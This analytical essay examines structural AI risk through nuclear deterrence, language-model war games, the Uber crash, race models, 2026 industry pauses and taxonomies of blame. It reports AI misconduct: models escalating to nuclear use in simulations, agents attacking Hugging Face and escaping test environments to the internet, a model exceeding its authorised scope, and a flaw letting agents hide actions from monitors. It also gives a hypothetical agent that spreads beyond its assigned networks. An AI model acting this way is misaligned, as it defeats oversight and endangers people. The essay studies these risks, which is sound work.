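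Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute added routes to war that don't depend on hidden missiles. It compared AI to the combustion engine, which made possible the strategic bombing and fast armoured offensives of the Second World War, though it is hard to blame any one inventor or company for them. A technology can move power from one country to another, which creates the commitment problem Fearon described. It can also change the balance between offence and defence, making war more tempting or countries more afraid of attack. Dafoe also expected "turbulence", in which agreements between countries, companies and social groups break down and some try to seize an advantage while they can.

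Later writers have applied the argument about power to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at nearly every intellectual task. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that if governments believe AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a motive to attack a rival before the rival builds it. The motive is strongest when the rival cannot make a believable promise not to use AGI that way. Such an attack would start a preventive war in Fearon's sense, and it could happen before anyone had built AGI.

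Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three dangers of a race to AGI, along with losing the race and losing control of the technology. They attribute the danger of war partly to fears of a shift in power and partly to the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI has no obvious units, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's systems. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war, and refuse terms that either would accept if it were better informed.

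They give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss very powerful AI as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might accept a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The leading AI countries also already disagree over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

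I find the doubts more convincing for now, but they depend partly on governments not believing that AGI is close. Convincing evidence would remove that restraint, though attacking a nuclear power would still be expensive and dangerous.

Extremely capable AI also reopens the question of the submarines. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, nobody should be confident about whether such a machine could disarm a nuclear power. The same paper lists ways in which AGI could make war less likely, for example by helping to monitor arms agreements or reducing misperception.

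### Language models as leaders

Several researchers have asked language models to play national leaders in imaginary crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models. In each run, one model played all eight countries for fourteen turns, choosing each time from 27 actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. The runs began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

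Unlike the other 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had models imitate the same teams. The people and the models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95 per cent of games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

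These experiments are a warning against letting such models make the decisions, though there were only twenty-one games, no real lives were at stake, and models change quickly. But the experiments hardly test the structural claim, in which people make the decisions and AI changes the situation they face, because the researchers fixed the situation and the AI made the decisions. If a real government gave a model authority to fire and it fired when no official would have, that would be closer to an accident than to a structural risk.

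Fear of a first strike can persuade a government to delegate launch decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues think automatic launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but those promises would be hardest to keep when leaders had only minutes to respond. Payne's result with the deadline suggests that the time pressure that leads a government to delegate could also make the model more aggressive.

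### What evidence would settle it

The structural claim holds only if governments believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made nuclear forces or networks more vulnerable, and act on that belief in ways that make war more likely.

Navies keep their detection ranges secret, but their reactions are harder to hide. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and its navy's top shipbuilding priority is the next class of missile submarine. If it started escorting its missile submarines or kept them close to home, that would be strong evidence that it no longer believed they could stay hidden at sea. If they still patrol alone in the 2040s, Stefanick's forecast will look right.

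Evidence that a country believes AI threatens its forces has to refer to AI specifically, because the country might move its missiles more often or prepare to launch on warning in response to better interceptors or more accurate conventional weapons. Internal documents or interviews could separate these motives. For *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders about topics including AI's effects on deterrence. Researchers could ask officials in several countries directly whether they still trust their forces to survive.

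War games with human players could test whether such beliefs change decisions. Researchers could give every team the same crisis but tell only half that the enemy can now track their missiles. If the warned teams fired earlier or handed authority to local commanders more often, that would support the structural argument. The argument would be weaker if they mostly hid their forces better and kept negotiating, as the Soviet Union's behaviour in the 1980s suggests they might.

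Years without a nuclear war would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. If AI doubled the annual risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the chance of getting through ten years without a nuclear war would fall only from about 95 to 90 per cent.

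## The claim that competition can defeat one developer's caution

The other half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is that a company or an army may know an AI system is unsafe and still go ahead with it, because it expects a competitor to do so if it holds back. If this happens often, persuading one developer to be careful achieves little, since less careful ones will take its place. The 2019 article supports the claim with a car crash and a remark by a defence official.

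### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the account Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave eleven months later, commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to save her, but that Uber's engineers had disabled it. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

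The two quoted a phrase, "dangerous trade-offs with safety", that also appears in a report by Business Insider, whose journalists spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Managers feared that the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project and end their very well-paid jobs, and they planned to take him on a demonstration ride. In November 2017 the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a public demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

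The email gave safety as the reason. A sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and the engineers expected the human operator at the wheel to take over if the danger was real. Business Insider reported that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by the wish to please the boss. It also described pressure to catch up with rivals, but did not link that pressure to the decision about the brakes. The timing is suggestive, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe stated the motive more firmly than this evidence supports.

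The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. According to the car's data, its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

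The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the hardest braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision. It then waited one second, as Uber had designed it to in case of a false alarm, before sounding an alert and beginning to brake gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The commentators who blamed the vision software were therefore partly right. When Uber later simulated the crash with improved software, the car recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

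The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in seventeen and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and was leaving Volvo's system on, so the obstacle was not hard to remove.

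The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, since an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes and traced them to an inadequate "safety culture". It also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention rival companies or the new chief executive in its findings.

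By the 2019 test, which asks how much lower the risk would have been if one person had behaved differently, this looks like an ordinary accident, though a different operator might well have done the same. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber seldom checked whether operators were obeying its ban on phones, yet it caught 18 of them breaking it in less than a year. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

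This decision is better evidence of competitive pressure than the one about the brakes. According to Business Insider, the whole industry measured progress by the miles a car drove without human help, and some of Uber's staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used almost the same image, but Sumwalt traced the chain to Uber alone, which had not put safety first. Uber put a second person back in each car, set up a separate safety department and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, even though Google's Waymo and General Motors had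 never stopped testing. Uber made these changes only after a death and a suspension by Arizona's governor, but competition did not prevent them.

The stronger structural cause was the lack of rules. The federal government asked developers for a safety report but didn't require one. By late 2019 sixteen had submitted one, while California alone had given 62 developers permission to test. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and urged states to examine each developer's safety plan before allowing tests. Such rules bind every developer at once, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

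### Weapons at machine speed

The military example comes from Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence until 2017. Officials like him knew that weapons able to choose and attack targets by themselves could fail dangerously, but such weapons are also fast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Work, who thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

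Work was describing restraint that lasts as long as the other side's does. His position resembles that of Rousseau's hunters, who may abandon the stag because they distrust one another. Reliable inspection could preserve this kind of restraint by letting each government see that the other was keeping to it. But if each government would build the weapons whatever the other did, inspection would achieve nothing without a penalty for building them.

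Restraint on autonomous weapons is hard to verify by inspection. A drone that waits for a person to approve each shot can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. A false report that an enemy has stopped requiring human approval could be enough to end the restraint on both sides.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already expressed the worry about careless competition as a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability *s* and causes a disaster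 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own ability or its rivals'. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

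With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, this gives *s* = 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

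Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher μ, because teams gain less from skimping on safety when ability matters more to the result. Having fewer teams usually helps too, but if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

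Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of the teams' abilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with *e* = 1, chooses *s* = 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

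In this model, one team's caution does little to reduce the risk. If one of the five teams that know nothing switches from *s* = 0.4 to complete safety while the others stay at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3, and the risk of disaster falls only from 60 per cent to 58. The careful team's expected payoff drops from 0.08 to 0.03. If all five were completely safe, there would be no risk, and each could expect 0.20. They would all be better off with an agreement to be safe, but no team can bring that about alone.

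The model shows how competition could defeat caution, but it is not evidence that this happens. It assumes that only the first AI matters, that precautions always slow a team down, and that customers and courts have no influence. In 2026 several companies sell systems of similar ability, and a customer may prefer the one less likely to do something it shouldn't.

### One careful developer among five

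Without a race, the same one-agent test gives a different result. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). It falls to 59 per cent if one developer becomes perfectly safe, and to 41 per cent if all five halve their risk.

The figure of 41 per cent makes collective action look better than it is, because the five developers together cut more risk than the one developer did. A fair comparison would spread one developer's 20-point cut evenly, so that each of the five goes down to 16 per cent. The total is then 58 per cent, almost the same as when one developer makes the whole cut. If the risks are independent and the other developers don't react, nothing defeats one developer's caution. Its effect is small because there are five developers. With only two, it would reduce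 the total from 36 per cent to 20.

The result changes if rivals react. If the other four developers take customers or staff from the careful one and hurry to use the advantage, and each one's risk rises from 20 to a little over 24 per cent, the total is back at 67 per cent. A fairly small reaction is therefore enough to cancel everything the careful developer achieved. Rivals may also copy its precautions, in which case its caution reduces the total risk by more than its own share.

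The developers' risks can be dependent in other ways too. If one firm is so far ahead that only its system is powerful enough to be dangerous, the total risk is that firm's 20 per cent, and the firm can remove all of it by being careful, as long as it stays ahead. If instead all five rely on the same flawed method, either all of them cause a disaster or none does. The total risk is again 20 per cent, but one developer's caution does not reduce it.

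### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

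This is the year's best evidence for the structural claim. A company known for its caution had made that caution depend on its rivals, much as Work expected the Pentagon to do. The condition it chose was a significant lead, and in the race model the size of the lead determines the leader's level of safety. Still, a company that wants to go faster has a motive to blame its competitors.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn fits the claim less well. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September it stopped again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

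The second pause stopped training and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of their test environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

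OpenAI also shelved a product launch, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October but had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading developer can pause without waiting for the others. Anthropic also paused, announcing on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. But the pauses were short, and rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, since a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell and a company whose agents attack outsiders may end up in court. Commercial pressure can therefore favour care as well as speed, which the race model leaves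 out.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. One company's caution reduced risks elsewhere, though nobody can say whether it changed the total risk by much.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across the world. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, because a company can do that alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment, according to ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to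 slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). The one-agent test misses responses like Altman's because it holds everybody else's behaviour fixed.

The companies' agreement did not extend to slowing down, which no company can do for the others. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He in effect denied the structural claim, since he trusted each company to hold back when it had reason to. OpenAI took the opposite view on 9 September, when it asked for mandatory national rules.

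On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets the same expectations for six competitors, but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

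Over the year, companies acted alone when the danger came from their own systems and the delay was a matter of weeks. Anthropic withdrew the one promise that could have set it back much further, an open-ended pause while competitors carried on. Competition seems to limit a company's caution rather than rule it out. GPT-6.1 Astra may provide a better test. The structural claim will look too pessimistic if OpenAI keeps the model off the market for many months while rivals sell stronger ones, and right if OpenAI releases a similar model as soon as a rival overtakes it.

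### Collective norms

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that leaders could agree on shared norms and institutions once they realised that structural risks are collective and that they could all gain from reducing them. In the race model, all the teams can also gain from reducing the risk, but the model shows why an agreement to do so needs enforcement. Suppose the five teams that know nothing about their abilities, with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, agree on complete safety, and one of them secretly cuts its safety to 0.7. Its chance of winning rises from 20 to 35 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.20 to about 0.25, while everyone now faces a risk of disaster of about 10 per cent. A modest penalty would remove the temptation, but only if somebody could detect the cheating.

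One of the 2019 article's two precedents was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each superpower feared that the other's missile defences would weaken its ability to retaliate, and would have responded to them with more missiles. The treaty involved only two parties, and their satellites could see the large radars and launch sites that a national defence would need. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed only that such agreements had worked "at least for a while".

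The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted longer and involves almost every country. It set a timetable for phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and gave poorer countries more time and, later, money. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a government that refused to join lost customers instead of gaining them. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell, which helped.

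Neither precedent fits AI closely. No substitute offers the same profits as a more capable model, and although satellites can detect a large data centre, they cannot show what is being trained there or how carefully. An AI agreement would need inspectors inside the companies, and early experience suggests that inspection would be hard. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October they disclosed several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

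## The objection that every AI risk has structural causes

Commercial pressure played some part in the Uber crash, which looks like an accident, and the same could be true of almost any harm from AI. If incentives contribute to every accident and every misuse, then every AI risk is structural, and the category is no use for sorting risks. Researchers disagree about what follows from this objection. Sam Clarke stopped treating structural risk as a category, David Krueger decided that it covers most of the danger, and Kyle Kilian kept it and divided it into three parts.

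### Structure as a perspective

Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone after noticing that people on discussion forums used "structural risk" to mean different things. He thought this did little harm when people only meant that technology can be dangerous without malice or incompetence. It matters more when someone claims that a certain share of existential risk from AI (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) is structural. People can look at any risk from a structural perspective, so in Clarke's view it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural.

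Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent. For 12 of those points, the catastrophe needs both a technical flaw and a race that leads companies to ignore it. For 5 points it needs only the flaw, and for 3 only the race. Ending the race would remove 15 points, so 75 per cent of the risk is structural. Fixing the flaw would remove 17 points, so 85 per cent of it is technical. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 160 per cent because each includes the 12 points that need both causes.

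Clarke suggested asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. In the example, the reductions are 15 and 17 points, and the sensible choice depends on what each measure would cost.

Clarke and Whittlestone did find it useful to distinguish two groups of risks, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers may publish a language model because publication helps their careers, and others then use it for mass misinformation. Or competent, well-meaning companies and armies may hand more and more control to AI systems to avoid falling behind, until the systems are effectively in charge. The second group is other risks that AI partly causes, though the immediate cause of harm may have nothing to do with AI.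 For example, a nuclear war could start because AI has exposed hidden missiles, or dangerous biotechnology could arrive sooner because AI speeds up research.

Both groups overlap with accident and misuse. Misinformation, for instance, requires someone to lie, although the nuclear case doesn't require anyone to be malicious or incompetent. The difference still matters to engineers, who can reduce the first kind of risk by building better systems, but a more reliable AI system would not make mobile missile launchers harder to find by satellite.

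A later commenter under the post, apparently Clarke himself, thought even this was mostly unnecessary abstraction. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. One could call an event an accident if it was "mostly" caused by incompetence, but nobody can say what "mostly" means.

### Krueger's complaint about "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, recommended Clarke's post as a primer and then made the kind of claim Clarke had advised against. He thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expected companies to release AI systems recklessly, without accounting for the harm to others, because he thought this normally happens with any technology that has large side effects until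 somebody regulates it.

His main objection was to the choice between accident and misuse. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses the people who built the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought neither word describes most people, who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal gain.

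Several AI safety researchers replied that "accident" excuses nobody. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that people call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought that "structural", Krueger's preferred word, sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but saw a danger in dropping "structural", because people who hear only about accidents may think that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

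Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, wanted a word for the case where an AGI kills everyone although the people who switched it on did not want that, to distinguish it from the case where it kills everyone because they wanted it to. Specialists may think the second case too silly to need a name, but Byrnes had found that newcomers assume he means that one, even after he has corrected them many times, because a murderous human seems more realistic to them than a machine out of control. He also pointed out that calling something an accident does not rule out blame, since President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of it.

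Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a similar line, between terrible outcomes that the developers intended and those they did not. If a man tried to become dictator with an AI and lost control of it, Bensinger would call that an accident, because the man's wishes had no effect on the outcome. Bensinger also doubted that harsher terms would help, because a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

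Krueger asked what Bensinger meant by "intend". A developer may want an outcome or only know that it is likely, and Krueger told Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes gave up the idea that "accident" and "misuse" cover every case. If two countries at war each order an AGI to win, and the AGIs together kill everyone, each AGI has done roughly what its generals wanted. Byrnes would not call this an accident, or necessarily misuse. Krueger accepted that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification when Amodei and colleagues drew it in 2016.

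Much of the remaining disagreement was about what "accident" means in English, and usage supports both sides. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Safety engineers, however, use it for any loss that nobody wanted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies their methods to AI, distinguishes accidents in this sense from hazards, the conditions that can lead to them.

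Some writers on AI use the narrow sense of "accident" that worried Krueger. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as harm that occurs although developers had good intentions and followed "reasonable safety practices". One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986 when a seal failed. But the evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Challenger hardly fits the survey's definition, and a reader who trusted the label would mistake a decision made against advice for bad luck.

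### Five degrees of blame

Lawyers have words for the ground between these two. A commenter under Clarke's post listed five degrees of culpability, and Krueger's post includes a similar slide adapted from Henry Ashton:

- **Intent:** a person wants the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** he doesn't want it but knows it will follow, like a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo.
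- **Recklessness:** he knows there is a chance of harm and goes ahead.
- **Negligence:** he doesn't know about the danger but should have.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected him to know.

Misuse corresponds to intent, but writers use "accident" for anywhere from one to all four of the other degrees. Byrnes counts as an accident any harm that the developers did not want, which includes every degree from oblique intent down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the word only for the last degree. Krueger was mainly worried about recklessness and negligence. Seb Farquhar, who also replied to the post, read him as saying that negligent but unintended harm might account for most of the risk, and placed such harm between accident and misuse.

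The scale is hard to apply to organisations, however, because it grades what one person knew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights, and that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies and argues that they may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. A court might still call such a company negligent, since it would ask what a reasonable company would have noticed. But Bensinger's researcher could be right that he never felt reckless.

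Classifying by intention also works better for some kinds of AI risk than for others. *The AI risk repository* (2024) collects descriptions of AI risks from other publications and codes each by who or what causes the harm and whether it is deliberate. Descriptions of misuse consistently involved people acting on purpose, and descriptions of unfair discrimination or false information generally involved an AI system causing harm unintentionally. Descriptions of risks from interactions between AI systems varied more, and the most common combination of cause and intention accounted for only 32 per cent of them. The coding reflects how writers describe risks, which may differ from how the harms would come about.

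### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. Its method comes from safety engineers, who list possible failures by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, so that every case falls into a category. *TASRA*'s questions are about the people who created the AI.

| Question, in order | Type of risk if the answer is no |
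|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization (if yes, 6. State weaponization) |

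The first type is the closest to structural risk, and Critch and Russell cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they introduced it. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share-trading programs built separately by many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.

The fourth type, willful indifference, describes the conduct Krueger complained about. Critch and Russell illustrated it with a story in which a company's automated testing system learns to win customers by making them cause each other problems that only the company's products can solve. Some staff object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing because nobody can understand the system.

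Critch and Russell admitted that covering every case proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their questions also miss two distinctions. They cover what the creators expected but not what they should have expected, so type 3 includes both a company that never looked for a danger and one that looked hard and was unlucky. The legal scale would separate the two. And because the first question is only about who made the technology, a company that takes risks for fear of its rivals is classified the same way as one that takes them out of greed.

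### Kilian's three kinds of structural risk

Kilian thought a separate category was worth keeping because dramatic failures and attacks get public attention, while slower changes in trust, power and incentives get little. His first kind of structural risk, "antecedent structural causes", covers pressures and customs that exist before any particular AI hazard. For example, software developers traditionally publish their work for anyone to use. If they do this with a powerful model that turns out to be dangerous, they cannot recall it. The second kind, "antecedent AI system causes", covers changes that AI makes to society, such as when social media algorithms push people towards more extreme opinions.

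Kilian acknowledged that these two kinds resemble Clarke's two groups, but he added a third, "deleterious feedback loops", in which each side of the relationship makes the other worse. He described how China's removal of barriers between civilian and military research increased American distrust, and how the United States then restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A black market in chips followed, and China sped up its own chip industry. Studying the effect in only one direction would miss how rivalry and chip policy can drive each other.

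The scheme doesn't really answer the objection. Kilian wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes the third kind hard to separate from the others, and he called the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". He put the use of AI to design a biological weapon under AI system causes, although it is clearly misuse. He also granted that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. The feedback loops are still useful as a warning to policymakers that an adversary may react to a remedy in a way that makes the original problem worse.

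### One rushed release

An invented case shows how these schemes differ. A company builds an AI agent that finds and repairs faults in business computer networks, and plans six months of tests. After two months, a rival announces a similar product. The company's safety staff warn of a one in ten chance that the agent will spread to networks it was never asked to work on, but the managers release it anyway. It spreads and shuts down the computers of several hospitals, and 120 patients die, an outcome nobody wanted.

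Two other versions of the case each change one fact. In the second version, the managers cancel the tests before anyone can discover the danger, so there is no warning. In the third, there is a warning but no rival, and the chief executive is simply impatient.

| Scheme | Warning and rival | Rival, no warning | Warning, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes and Bensinger | Accident | Accident | Accident |
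| Legal scale | Recklessness | Negligence | Recklessness |
| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference | Worse than expected | Willful indifference |
| Kilian | Structural cause | Structural cause | Accident |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Accident with structural causes | Accident with structural causes | Accident |

Byrnes and Bensinger ask whether anybody wanted the harm, so their answer is the same in every version of the case. Under the legal scale and Critch and Russell's questions, the answer depends on the warning and not on the rival, while for Kilian and Clarke it is the reverse. Krueger would call the first version both reckless and structural, which is consistent because "reckless" is about blame and "structural" is about causes.

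Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one person's behaviour also helps answer the objection. By that test, even the first version is not a structural risk, because one manager with enough authority could have insisted on the tests and saved the patients. It would be structural if the rival's agent had the same flaw and was about to go on sale untested, since a delay would then have changed only whose product shut down the hospitals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies a similar test to one of its four risk areas.

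The best reply to the objection is to call a risk structural only if it would remain after one actor changed its behaviour. Nearly every AI risk has a structural cause, but far fewer would pass this test, so the category excludes some risks. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what rivals would have done, which investigators can seldom establish after a disaster and forecasters can only guess beforehand.

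### Where the choice of words has consequences

The label matters little for preventing such a disaster, as long as people look beyond the first cause they find. The hospitals needed a safer agent, managers who listened to warnings, and probably a rule that bound the rival too. An accident investigator who also asked about incentives and a structural theorist who also asked about the software would both recommend all of these.

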